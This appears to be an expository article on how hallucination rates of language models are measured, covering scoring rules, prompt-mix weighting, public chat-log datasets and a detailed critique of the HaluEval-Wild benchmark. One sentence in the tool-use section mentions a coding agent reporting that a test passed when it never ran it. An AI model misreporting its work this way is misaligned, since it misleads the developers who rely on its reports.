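# Sampling hallucination test prompts from real user conversations

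## What a hallucination rate measures and why the prompts matter

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to produce likely continuations of whatever a user types. Their answers are fluent whether or not they are accurate. A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Companies often publish a hallucination rate when they release a new model. To measure it, testers send the model a set of prompts (messages of any kind, not just questions) and check the answers.

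For most tests, researchers wrote or chose the prompts themselves. A fixed set of such prompts is called a *curated benchmark*. Other tests take their prompts from records of real conversations. These records may be public chat datasets, summaries of usage, or a company's own *production traffic*, meaning the conversations that users have with a deployed model. The reason to use real conversations is that a model's hallucination rate depends on the mix of requests it receives, and the mix that researchers write can be very different from the mix that users send.

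### What counts as a hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. OpenAI's post about the same research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, and all three answers fit that definition.

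Other researchers define hallucination differently. In *HaluEval*, an early hallucination benchmark, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark unverifiable and irrelevant content as well as false content. When asked for the oldest photo of a cat, ChatGPT named an 1840 daguerreotype by Antoine Claudet, which counted as a hallucination because available sources could not confirm it. *HalluScore* (2026) uses a narrower definition. It classifies a wrong answer that expresses doubt as an "error" rather than a hallucination, because the model did not present it as fact. The same answers could therefore get different hallucination rates under the two definitions.

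A "faithfulness" hallucination departs from the material the user supplied, while a "factuality" hallucination conflicts with the outside world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the first kind with a model's summary that says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the news article being summarized says the regulator approved it in 2019. The definition above, false *or* unsupported, covers both kinds. Faithfulness matters for tests built from logs because users paste in documents and ask about them, which never happens in a trivia benchmark.

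### Counting errors: claims, answers and abstentions

Suppose an answer to a biography request contains ten factual claims, one of them wrong. The *claim-level error rate*, the share of individual claims that are wrong, is 10%. The *response-level error rate* is the share of whole answers with at least one error of a stated severity, and by that measure this whole answer counts as a failure. The two rates can differ widely over many answers. Take ten answers of ten claims each, with ten errors in total. If all ten errors are in one answer, both rates are 10%. If each answer has one error, the claim-level rate is still 10%, but the response-level rate is 100%.

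OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with that model, reports both measures. In its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of the claims made by OpenAI's older o3 model were wrong, and 22.0% of its answers had a major error. o3 averaged 7.7 correct claims per answer, which implies roughly one wrong claim per answer. Since fewer than a quarter of answers had a major error, most of the wrong claims must have been minor or concentrated in a few answers. OpenAI's severity rules also differ between documents. The response-level rate in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts any error at all, so it can't sensibly be compared with the major-error rate in the GPT-5 card.

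*Abstention* means declining to answer or admitting ignorance, as in "I don't know when he was born." A model that abstained on everything would never hallucinate and would be useless, so the rate needs reading alongside the abstentions. OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions:

| | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
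| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it is wrong nearly three times as often, on 75% of all questions compared with 26%. The gap is much smaller when the denominator includes only the questions each model attempted, with o4-mini wrong on 76% and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 54%.

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary scoring encourages guessing like o4-mini's. If a right answer earns a point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1−*t*) points for a wrong answer. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

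In large tests, a *grader* usually decides which claims are wrong. A grader is a language model that judges another model's answers, often with web search. If an answer dates a bridge to 1932, the grader looks up the bridge and marks the date true or false. In one procedure that OpenAI describes, o3 lists every relevant factual claim in an answer. Another instance of o3 then takes the claims in batches of ten, along with the original prompt and answer, checks them online and marks each true, false or unsure.

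### The rate as a weighted sum

Kalai and colleagues write a model's error rate as a sum over prompts: the probability of each prompt, times the probability that the model gives a wrong response to it. Grouping prompts into kinds makes this easier to use. If kind *k* makes up a share *w* of the test and the model errs on a fraction *h* of prompts of that kind, the overall rate is

$$H = \sum_k w_k h_k$$

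The *h* values describe the model. The *w* values are the *prompt distribution*, the mix of requests the test draws from, and they come entirely from whoever assembled the test.

In a hypothetical example, Model A errs on 40% of obscure factual questions and 2% of everyday requests, while Model B errs on 30% and 4%, respectively.

| Share of obscure questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 30% |
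| 50% | 21% | 17% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 5.3% |

A test made only of obscure questions favours B. On traffic where one prompt in twenty is obscure, A's rate is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%, B's is 5.3%, and A is the better choice. The two rates are equal when one sixth of the prompts are obscure. An estimate that the true share is between 5% and 10% is therefore enough to choose A with confidence, but an estimate of 5% to 30% doesn't settle the choice because the range includes shares on both sides of one sixth.

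In *Measuring GEO Visibility*, Martinez (2026) works through the same arithmetic to measure how often AI-generated answers mention a brand, and points out that reweighting can reverse a ranking only when each system does better than the other on some kind of prompt. If A had beaten B on both kinds, no reweighting would have put B ahead, though the size of A's lead would still have depended on the mix.

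In practice, one model can outperform another on some subjects and do worse on others. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared model rankings across test sets that were assembled by different methods and so had different mixes of subjects. The distribution of a model's ranks differed significantly in 53.3% of the comparisons in English and 54.4% in Korean, and some pairs of models swapped places. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) studied LMArena, a site where visitors vote between competing models' answers, and found that rankings diverged sharply in categories such as data processing and mathematics. Neither paper is specifically about hallucination, so they support the idea that the mix of prompts can change rankings but don't show how large the effect is for false statements.

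If testers pool all claims, a claim-level rate also weights each answer by its number of claims, so an answer with twenty claims counts ten times as much as an answer with two. Suppose obscure questions make up 5% of prompts and draw biographies with twenty claims each, while everyday requests draw answers with two claims each. The obscure questions then supply about a third of all the claims. A claim-level rate can therefore depend heavily on answers with many claims, even when the mix of prompts matches real usage.

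The way prompts are selected can change the weight of each kind of conversation, even when nobody deliberately chooses a mix. A *representative sample* contains each kind about as often as production traffic does. Removing duplicate messages, a routine cleaning step, makes a sample less representative because a question that ten thousand people asked then counts once. Martinez notes that giving each distinct text equal weight turns a distribution of events into a distribution of types. Testers also depart from production traffic, this time on purpose, when they use *failure-selected prompts*, which they choose because an earlier model answered them badly. HaluEval used a similar method. Li and colleagues started with 52,000 instructions from Alpaca, a dataset for training models, had ChatGPT answer each three times, and kept the 5,000 on which its answers agreed least. Annotators found hallucinations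 in 977 of the answers, or 19.5%. The benchmark labels these prompts "general user queries", but they came from a training set and were selected because ChatGPT answered them inconsistently, so the 19.5% rate is very weak evidence of how often ChatGPT's users encountered hallucinations.

### Three ways to turn a log into a test

The simplest way to get a test prompt from a real conversation is to copy a user's message out of the log and send it to the model under test. This keeps typos, odd phrasing, half-wrong assumptions and, if the sampling is fair, the proportions of different tasks, but it loses whatever came earlier in the conversation. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) invents a laptop shopper who asks for something light for travel, adds a $900 limit and Linux support, and then writes "Not that one. Which is better?" That last message is close to meaningless without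 the earlier ones.

Tannenbaum looked for this pattern in 670 commercial conversations and 7,463 from PRISM, a public dataset of chats with participants from many countries, using keyword rules to detect nine kinds of detail, such as budget, location and corrections. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of the PRISM ones, the final message lacked at least one kind of detail that had appeared earlier. Among conversations with five or more user messages, the figure was above 70% in both datasets. Tannenbaum did not rerun the messages with and without their history, so the results don't show how often the missing detail would change an answer, let alone make it false. Testers can avoid the problem by using only opening messages, but then they measure only first answers.

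**Extracting a topic.** Testers can instead take a name or subject from the conversation and write a new question about it. For example, "My landlord says the new rent law lets him do this, is that right?" becomes "Explain the new rent law." The new question makes sense on its own, has the same form for every topic, and has an answer that is well suited to checking against a reference text. It also reveals less of the user's private information. The resulting prompts still reflect which subjects people bring to chatbots, but they omit the user's task and the landlord's possibly false claim, which may have been what would lead the model into an error.

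Rewording a question can change whether a model answers it correctly. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) argues that when a model gets a fact right under one phrasing and wrong under another, the right answers deserve as much caution as the wrong ones. An extracted question may therefore miss an error that the user's own wording would have produced, or produce one that the user's wording would not have. Some evidence also suggests that real users ask riskier questions than simulated users do. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found more hallucinations when assistants talked with people than with simulated users, and attributes this to people's more specific requests, such as a particular weather forecast or a web address for learning a skill. I would put limited weight on the gap, though, because the human participants flagged errors in their own chats while outside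 annotators judged the simulated ones.

**Replaying the conversation.** A *conversation prefix* is everything in a conversation up to and including a chosen user message. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take prefixes from OpenAI's traffic, discard what came after, and have a new model write the next answer. Replay keeps the most detail, including the user's wording, a budget mentioned two messages earlier, and a pasted document, so it also needs the most sensitive data.

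Testing a model on the prefix of a real conversation still falls short of real use. An older model wrote the earlier answers in the prefix, and the user was reacting to those. A better model might never have provoked a reply like "that's not what I meant." Search results and other outside resources may have changed since the original conversation. The test also stops after one answer. Continuing with the user's old messages would be worse, because they might not make sense as replies to the new model's answers, a risk Martinez also raises.

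### Why real prompts are hard to grade

Unlike SimpleQA questions, which each have one recorded right answer, logged messages come with no answer key. The grader has to identify the claims in a response, decide which can be checked and find evidence, and it can make mistakes at each step. OpenAI had people independently assess claims that its grader had extracted from answers to production-like prompts, and they agreed with the grader's verdicts 75% of the time. After inspecting the disagreements, the company concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This is some reassurance about missed errors, but it leaves more doubt about whether there is a fixed truth for the grader to match.

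False alarms distort a measured hallucination rate most when errors are rare, as they are in ordinary traffic. Suppose 2% of claims are wrong, and a grader catches 90% of those but also flags 3% of the correct ones. The measured rate will be about 4.7%, and most of the "hallucinations" will be correct claims flagged by mistake. On a hard benchmark with a true rate of 40%, the same grader would give a rate of 37.8%, which is close to the true one.

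Some requests produce no factual claims to check. OpenAI lists writing and coding among ChatGPT's most common uses. A false statement in a short story is not a hallucination, because it isn't presented as fact, and a request to tidy up an email may produce no factual claims. Testers have to decide whether to include such answers in the denominator. If 60% of prompts call for no facts and the model errs on 10% of the rest, the response-level rate is 4% over all prompts and 10% over factual prompts. Both rates are correct, but a reader who sees only one can't calculate the other.

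Some factual requests have no determinable answer because the information is unavailable or the question is ambiguous. OpenAI gives this as a reason why accuracy in real use will never reach 100%. The right response may be to abstain or to ask what the user meant, but a grader that looks for false claims won't reward either. When a message depends on earlier ones, the grader also needs to see all the earlier messages, or it may mark a good answer to "which is better?" as unsupported.

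### What curated benchmarks are still good for

Using questions with known answers avoids much of this grading difficulty. A fixed set of questions also lets different laboratories run the same test, or one laboratory repeat it a year later. This is harder with private logs, which other laboratories can't see and whose contents change over time. Martinez distinguishes a controlled benchmark, which compares systems on fixed cases, from a usage estimate, which tries to measure how often hallucinations occur in real use, and considers the benchmark misleading only when someone presents it as a usage estimate.

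Benchmarks also cover cases that a sample of traffic can miss. Williams and colleagues criticise ordinary test sets for narrow coverage and distorted selection, and because models can recognise them as tests, but consider them crucial for stress tests and rare risks. If one message in 10,000 asks about a dangerous drug interaction, a random sample of 10,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no such question, while a benchmark can include 500 of them.

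## Public chat logs and the people who contribute to them

Researchers outside the AI companies can't see production traffic, so they usually take real prompts from public datasets. Most people in these datasets found a particular website or installed a particular tool, and agreed to let strangers read what they typed, so they are not a random sample of chatbot users.

### Where the main datasets came from

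ShareGPT began as a browser extension that let ChatGPT users publish a conversation by clicking a button. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports that the extension collected more than 400,000 conversations and that 90,000 of them became a public dataset. By March 2023 researchers had trained a chatbot called Vicuna on ShareGPT conversations, so at least some of the data dates from the first few months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

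The team behind Vicuna then ran a free website, which later became LMArena, where visitors could chat with one model or compare two side by side. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations from the site, treating visitors' acceptance of the site's terms of use as consent. Nearly half of the conversations (490,712) were with one version of Vicuna, the site's default model, and only 7,304 were with GPT-4. Many of the follow-up messages therefore react to a weak model's answers.

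WildChat's creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and demos. In return, users agreed to the release of their transcripts. The one-million version contains 1,039,785 conversations from 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, analysed a newer version, WildChat-4.8M, which runs to 31 July 2025. Despite its name, the public release has about 3.2 million conversations. It includes each user's country, state and scrambled IP address.

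Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through a site for paid research participants. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. The researchers asked each of them for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial. The researchers told the models to reply in 50 words or fewer, so participants' follow-up messages respond to much shorter answers than a chatbot would normally give.

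ShareLM is a browser extension and a collection of chatbot conversations. The extension records a volunteer's chats on several sites, keeps them on the volunteer's computer for 24 hours, and then uploads whatever the volunteer hasn't deleted. The extension still had few users in 2024. The collection contains 2.3 million conversations involving more than 40 models. Most of these conversations come from existing datasets, including WildChat and PRISM, so a tester who combined ShareLM with WildChat would count many conversations twice.

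Several chatbots now have their own share buttons. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for the links these buttons create and collected conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. Of these conversations, 72% came from ChatGPT and fewer than 1,000 came from Claude. The ShareGPT and WildChat counts in the table come from the same paper.

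| Dataset | Collected | Conversations | Contributors | Languages | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | In use by March 2023 | 94,145 | No count | 41 | ChatGPT |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April–August 2023 | 1,000,000 | 210,479 IP addresses | 154 | 25, mostly open |
| WildChat-4.8M | March 2023–July 2025 | 3,199,860 | 1,833,730 IP addresses | 76 | OpenAI's GPT models |
| PRISM | November–December 2023 | 8,011 | 1,500 people | English | 21 |
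| ShareChat | April 2023–October 2025 | 142,808 | No overall count | 95 | Five companies' chatbots |

The language counts are rough. Zheng and colleagues' software detected 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Yan and colleagues list 65 for the same data.

*@GrokSet* (2026) contains 182,707 public threads from the social network X in which people talked to Grok between March and October 2025. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) is much smaller, with 2,155 conversations from 1,058 people, but it covers 20 language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

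### Logs that include tool use

Current chatbots search the web, read files and run programs. ShareChat records part of this activity because it keeps the sources that Perplexity and Grok cited, which appear in 49% of the Perplexity conversations and 57% of the Grok ones. Fuller records exist mainly for coding agents, which use a language model to edit files and run commands for a developer.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 coding sessions with 2 million tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file. The sessions came from developers who had installed a logging program, and the researchers warn that these developers are early adopters. About 69% of the data comes from one agent, Claude Code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* combines an earlier version of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions that developers had exported to GitHub using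 another tool.

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) didn't need volunteers, because GitHub already displays the logs of agents that run on its servers for public projects. The paper collected 635,886 sessions and 28 million tool calls from May 2025 to September 2026. Nearly all the sessions used GitHub's own Copilot agent, and 1.9% were started by failed automated checks rather than by a person.

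These logs record what each tool returned, so a grader could catch an agent that reports passing a test it never ran. They are much less useful for testing answers to everyday factual questions.

### Who finds the site

Hugging Face is a site for people who already work with AI models, and WildChat's contents reflect this. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with 2024 conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot for the general public. The table shows how the two differ, counting only people who used the service on ten days or fewer.

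| Subject | WildChat | Bing Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 21.6% | 3.5% |
| Programming | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Computers and electronics | 2.9% | 9.5% |
| Home and car | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Travel | 0.6% | 3.2% |

Overall, WildChat's mix of subjects was closest to that of Copilot's most active users. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, was 0.19 between WildChat and these users, compared with 0.28 between WildChat and the least active users. A divergence of zero would mean the two mixes were identical.

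The share of simple factual lookups probably matters more for a hallucination rate. Between April and September 2024, lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Copilot conversations. In WildChat, they fell from 32.2% to 16.6% between spring 2023 and August 2024. If a model made errors on 10% of lookups and 2% of other conversations, its error rate would be 5.9% on the later Copilot mix and 3.3% on the later WildChat mix. Copilot's mix isn't a neutral standard either, because Copilot is attached to a search engine and its users may look up more facts than ChatGPT's do.

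LMSYS-Chat-1M has a different bias because, according to Zheng and colleagues, most of the site's users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* describes the conversations as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models, and reports that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early in them. When Zheng and colleagues sorted a sample of prompts into 20 topics, five of the topics were about coding and software and three were unsafe. Someone who types a riddle to see which of two models fails is running an informal benchmark, even though the prompt appears in a log of real use.

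PRISM reached people who might never have visited such a site. About 10% of its participants were unfamiliar with language models, and only 7% used them every day. Even so, Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leans white, Western and educated. Their instructions also shaped the topics. Participants asked to discuss something controversial brought up abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, while those given a free choice were more likely to ask about recipes and travel. A tester interested in ordinary requests should probably use only the free-choice conversations, which make up 2,876 of the 7,463 in Tannenbaum's cleaned version.

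### What people hold back and what they share

WildChat's users knew before they typed that other people might read their conversations, and Yan and colleagues argue that this changes how people behave. ShareChat's users decided to share afterwards, which Yan and colleagues argue changes which conversations appear in the data.

What people withhold is hard to measure because it leaves no record. One rough check is to compare how often sensitive subjects come up in WildChat and in Copilot, whose users had not signed up to publish their chats. Among the less active users, health made up 4.7% of conversations in WildChat and 6.5% in Copilot, while law and politics made up 3.5% in WildChat and 3.4% in Copilot. These figures are only weak evidence that people avoided sensitive subjects altogether. They also don't rule out that people asked about an illness but left out their age or medication,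 which would make the prompt easier or harder to answer correctly.

What people choose to share has clearer effects. ShareChat conversations average 4.62 turns (a turn is a user message and its reply), compared with 1.61 in WildChat. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat and 6.05% in WildChat. People also rarely share uneventful chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) sampled about 100,000 WildChat conversations to compare with ChatGPT's traffic. They found that 3% consisted only of a greeting and about 67% had two user messages or fewer.

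People probably share some chats because the answer was impressive and others because it was absurdly wrong. When someone posts a chat to mock ChatGPT's mistake, the prompt is in effect selected because the model failed on it, even though no researcher chose it for that reason. Nobody knows how common each motive is in ShareGPT or ShareChat, so it's unclear whether their prompts are harder or easier than average.

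Coding logs are more likely to be biased towards success. Richards and colleagues point out that SWE-chat includes only developers who saved their logs alongside their code, so abandoned sessions are likely to be missing. The sessions Baumann and colleagues captured had a mean success rating of 73.2 out of 100. They calculated that if 10% of all sessions were abandoned, missing from the data and deserving of a zero, the true mean would be 65.9. If the missing share were 30%, it would be 51.2.

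### Heavy users and repeated templates

A few contributors can supply much of a dataset. Hicke and Tomlinson removed WildChat addresses with more than 161 conversations, along with those linked to more than three countries, states or languages, which probably belonged to shared networks. These 3,099 addresses were 0.17% of the total but accounted for about 677,000 conversations, or 21%.

Many WildChat conversations also begin with the same text because a person or program pasted the same instructions each time. Hicke and Tomlinson defined a template as an identical opening of 500 characters that appears in at least 100 conversations. By this definition, templates account for 39% of WildChat-4.8M. The most common one, an instruction to play a character in a video game's chat group, appears in 200,698 conversations. The next, a request for prompts to give to the image generator Midjourney,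 appears in 145,547. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, had already revealed a distinct cluster of these Midjourney requests in WildChat.

Nine of the ten largest templates appear in bursts after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson used only earlier conversations for their main analysis. A tester who does the same avoids most of this automated traffic but loses WildChat's newest conversations.

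Another large template, used in 33,691 conversations, is a request for a detailed description in Russian of a named film or television series. A model without web search could easily invent plot details for an obscure film. One such user can shift a log's hallucination rate. Imagine a log of 1,000 conversations. Six hundred people contributed one conversation each, and 10% of the model's answers to them contain an error. Another person used a script to request the other 400, all film descriptions, and 40% of those contain an error.

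| Cleaning step | Conversations left | Heavy user's share | Response-level error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 40% | 22.0% |
| Remove exact duplicates | 1,000 | 40% | 22.0% |
| Keep at most 10 per user | 610 | 1.6% | 10.5% |
| Keep one per template | 601 | 0.2% | 10.0% |

Removing exact duplicates has no effect because each request names a different film. A cap of ten per user cuts the measured rate by more than half, although the model hasn't changed. The 22% figure is correct for the conversations in this log, while the capped figure is closer to what a typical contributor experienced. To estimate the rate in production traffic, a tester would need to know how common scripted film requests are there, which the log doesn't show. The 400 conversations also reflect one person's habits, so they are less informative than their number suggests.

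A cap also requires a way to recognise users. WildChat has only scrambled IP addresses, so one person with a phone and a laptop may count as two users, and hundreds of students on a university network may count as one.

### What other cleaning steps remove

Many studies keep only English conversations, often because their tools or annotators work only in English. This leaves 478,498 conversations in the one-million version of WildChat, or 46%, and 777,453 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, or 78%. An error rate measured on these conversations may not hold for other languages. Even PRISM, which recruited English speakers, shrank from 8,011 conversations to 7,463 when Tannenbaum removed 488 that failed an English-language check and 60 flagged for personal information. Using different filters can also undermine comparisons between datasets. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) limited WildChat to users in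 the United States but took ShareChat conversations from anywhere, so some of the differences it found may be geographical.

OpenAI's moderation software flagged 54,427 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M as unsafe, about 5%, though Zheng and colleagues found that it missed many others. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* removed explicit and adversarial conversations from WildChat, as well as those in which the model immediately refused. Explicit stories contain few factual claims, so removing them raises the share of prompts that can produce a hallucination. Removing refusals can discard useful test prompts, because some of the prompts that one model refused might lead another to invent an answer.

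Some deduplication only corrects recording errors. Tannenbaum's first commercial export had 1,180 rows but only 823 distinct conversation IDs, so he kept the most complete copy of each conversation. Unlike merging identical questions from different people, removing these duplicates doesn't make the sample less representative.

Length limits can remove prompts that a hallucination test needs. For their topic analysis, Zheng and colleagues dropped messages shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536. "Who won the 1998 World Cup?" has 27 characters, so the lower limit would exclude it. The upper limit would exclude most messages with a long pasted document, and therefore many cases where a model might misreport what the user supplied.

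## HaluEval-Wild: hard questions filtered from shared chats

Cleaning a chat log changes its mix of prompts as a side effect, but Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) changed the mix on purpose in *HaluEval-Wild*. They started with about 100,000 ShareGPT conversations, which users had chosen to publish, and kept 500 questions that were likely to make a model hallucinate. Real people wrote these questions, but the sample is far from representative. The models tested date from 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. HaluEval-Wild is separate from Li and colleagues' HaluEval, which mainly tests whether models can recognise hallucinations in existing text.

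### From 100,000 conversations to 500 questions

Zhu and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT often used stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" and "As an AI language model" when a question was too hard for it. They found 4,270 questions by searching for these phrases. Any fixed list of phrases would miss many other hard questions, so they trained a classifier to find similar ones. They built it from Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, using the 4,270 questions and an equal number whose replies lacked the phrases. They held back a tenth of these examples for validation, and the classifier labeled 81.4% of those correctly.

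That accuracy figure measures agreement with the phrase search. It doesn't show how well the classifier predicts hallucinations, because nobody had checked whether ChatGPT's replies were false. Many were probably abstentions, such as "As an AI language model, I can't see your location", which contain no hallucination. The method therefore finds questions that ChatGPT declined to answer, assuming other models might answer them wrongly. It probably misses many questions to which ChatGPT confidently invented an answer, since those replies contain no apology.

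The classifier flagged 8,067 questions in the full dataset, about one for every twelve conversations. It had wrongly flagged 16% of the ordinary questions in the validation examples, and ordinary questions are far more common in the full dataset, so many of the 8,067 may not have been especially hard.

GPT-4 then sorted the candidates into five types. The table gives an example of each, with an answer that Zhu and colleagues present as a hallucination.

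| Type | Request | Hallucinated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope information | Where the user is | In the United States |
| Complex reasoning | A C++ program that lists the users on a Linux computer | Code with a loop that never gets past one user |
| Inappropriate content | A joke about women | A joke about a woman with a powder puff |
| Beyond text | How to give the model a picture | Attach it to an email or a message |
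| Confused or erroneous | Why it is incorrect that 10 + 9 is 19 | An explanation that contradicts itself |

Some candidates fitted none of these types. Zhu and colleagues left them out of the test but included them in the public release.

Two experts checked GPT-4's sorting and discarded misclassified questions. Zhu and colleagues also put each question to Alpaca, a weak early chatbot from Stanford, and dropped those it answered without hallucinating. They continued until they had 100 questions of each type, or 500 in total, about 6% of the candidates.

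In the first version of the paper, from March 2024, Zhu and colleagues searched only the opening exchange of each conversation and found 6,505 candidates. The later version describes a search of all user messages but reports the same scores for all nine models. The 500 test questions therefore probably stayed the same, and most are probably opening messages that make sense without earlier context.

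### How GPT-4 judged the answers

The questions had no answer key, so Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 write a reference answer to each one, using the five most relevant passages from a DuckDuckGo search on the question. GPT-4 then compared each tested model's answer with the reference answer. An answer passed if it was consistent with the reference or openly stated that the model couldn't do what the user asked.

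The judging instructions count nonsensical and irrelevant answers as hallucinations. They also tell GPT-4 that if an answer neither matches the reference nor admits a limitation, "the likelihood of a hallucination is high." A correct answer could therefore be judged a hallucination because the reference doesn't cover it.

To check the reference answers, three experts looked at 20 questions. They found hallucinations in four of GPT-4's answers (20%) without search and one (5%) with it. This supports the use of search, but the sample is too small to estimate precisely how many reference answers are wrong. With one error in 20, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 25%. Even at 5%, about 25 of the 500 reference answers would contain a hallucination.

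The experts also judged 20 answers each from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. They agreed with GPT-4's verdicts on 17 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers and 14 of GPT-4-Turbo's. GPT-4 and the experts flagged seven of GPT-4-Turbo's answers as hallucinations in total, but they both flagged only one of the seven. Their 70% agreement on that model was only slightly above the 67.5% expected if each had flagged the same number of answers at random. Zhu and colleagues suggest that errors are harder to spot in the more sophisticated answers of stronger models. Twenty answers are too few to be conclusive, but they give little reason to trust the exact hallucination rate for GPT-4-Turbo, the best model in the test.

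### What the models scored

The table shows response-level hallucination rates, with the rates for each type rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Model | Out of scope | Reasoning | Inappropriate | Beyond text | Confused | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 14% | 33% | 25% | 9% | 12% | 18.64% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 26% | 60% | 28% | 41% | 22% | 35.47% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 55% | 61% | 63% | 46% | 33% | 51.51% |
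| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 48% | 72% | 58% | 62% | 35% | 54.75% |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 54% | 73% | 58% | 65% | 33% | 56.45% |
| Mistral 7B | 61% | 69% | 72% | 45% | 40% | 57.43% |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 64% | 83% | 35% | 71% | 49% | 60.36% |
| Vicuna 13B | 48% | 90% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 61.57% |
| Alpaca 7B | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 99.20% |

Alpaca's 99.20% hallucination rate results almost entirely from how Zhu and colleagues chose the questions. They had already removed every question that Alpaca answered without hallucinating, so we can learn almost nothing from the rate about how often Alpaca hallucinated in general.

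Zhu and colleagues argue that knowledge distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, can produce a chatbot that does well on general benchmarks but hallucinates more. Their example is Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Vicuna does slightly better than Llama-2-Chat 13B on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, but hallucinates more on HaluEval-Wild (61.57% compared with 54.75%). This fits the argument, but it is only one pair of models. Alpaca, also a distilled model, can't serve as further evidence because they used it to select the questions. Vicuna's ShareGPT training data may have included some of the test questions, which makes its poor result more surprising.

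Zhu and colleagues also asked the Llama models to correct their own hallucinations. Llama-2-Chat 70B's hallucination rate fell from about 60% to 54%, and to 37% when the instructions described the kind of hallucination that the question tended to cause. According to the breakdown in the paper's first version, these hints cut the model's rate from 71% to 35% on requests beyond text, but only from 83% to 74% on complex reasoning. A model can pass by admitting that it can't handle pictures, so some of the improvement may have come from more abstentions. Real users also wouldn't normally supply such hints.

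### Why users did not meet an 18.64% rate

The main reason is that the questions were selected to be hard. If 8% of ordinary requests were as hard as the ones in HaluEval-Wild, and GPT-4-Turbo hallucinated on 18.64% of those and 2% of the rest, its overall rate would be 3.3%. The 8% and 2% are invented, and HaluEval-Wild has no data to replace them because Zhu and colleagues didn't test the models on the questions they filtered out.

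Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, give a rough idea of how much the filtering matters. They grouped LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations by topic, sampled 400 in proportion to group size, and had people check the 800 original answers. They found hallucinations in 31.4% of the answers. Vicuna, the most common model in that log, hallucinated at about twice that rate on HaluEval-Wild.

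The comparison is loose because the log also includes other models and the two studies used different judges. Ren and colleagues' sample isn't fully representative either, because they kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges and dropped topics dominated by code or stories. Their definition of hallucination is also broad, since 85 of the 251 hallucinations were answers that conflicted with the user's request, including one that described amphetamine when the user had asked how to make it.

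Zhu and colleagues gave each of the five types a 20% share, however common it was among the candidates, and this also affects the HaluEval-Wild average. An appendix charts the candidates by type. Weighting by those shares would put GPT-4-Turbo's average between 9%, its rate on requests beyond text, and 33%, its rate on complex reasoning. For example, if 60% of candidates were out of scope and each other type made up 10%, the average would be 16.3%. Even the exact shares would only give an estimate for hard candidates, because the chart leaves out the ordinary questions in ShareGPT.

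Reweighting could also reverse the ranking of two models. Mistral 7B has a lower average than Llama-2-Chat 70B, but it does much worse on inappropriate requests. If these requests made up more than about 26% of the test, with the other four types sharing the rest equally, Llama-2-Chat 70B would have the lower average.

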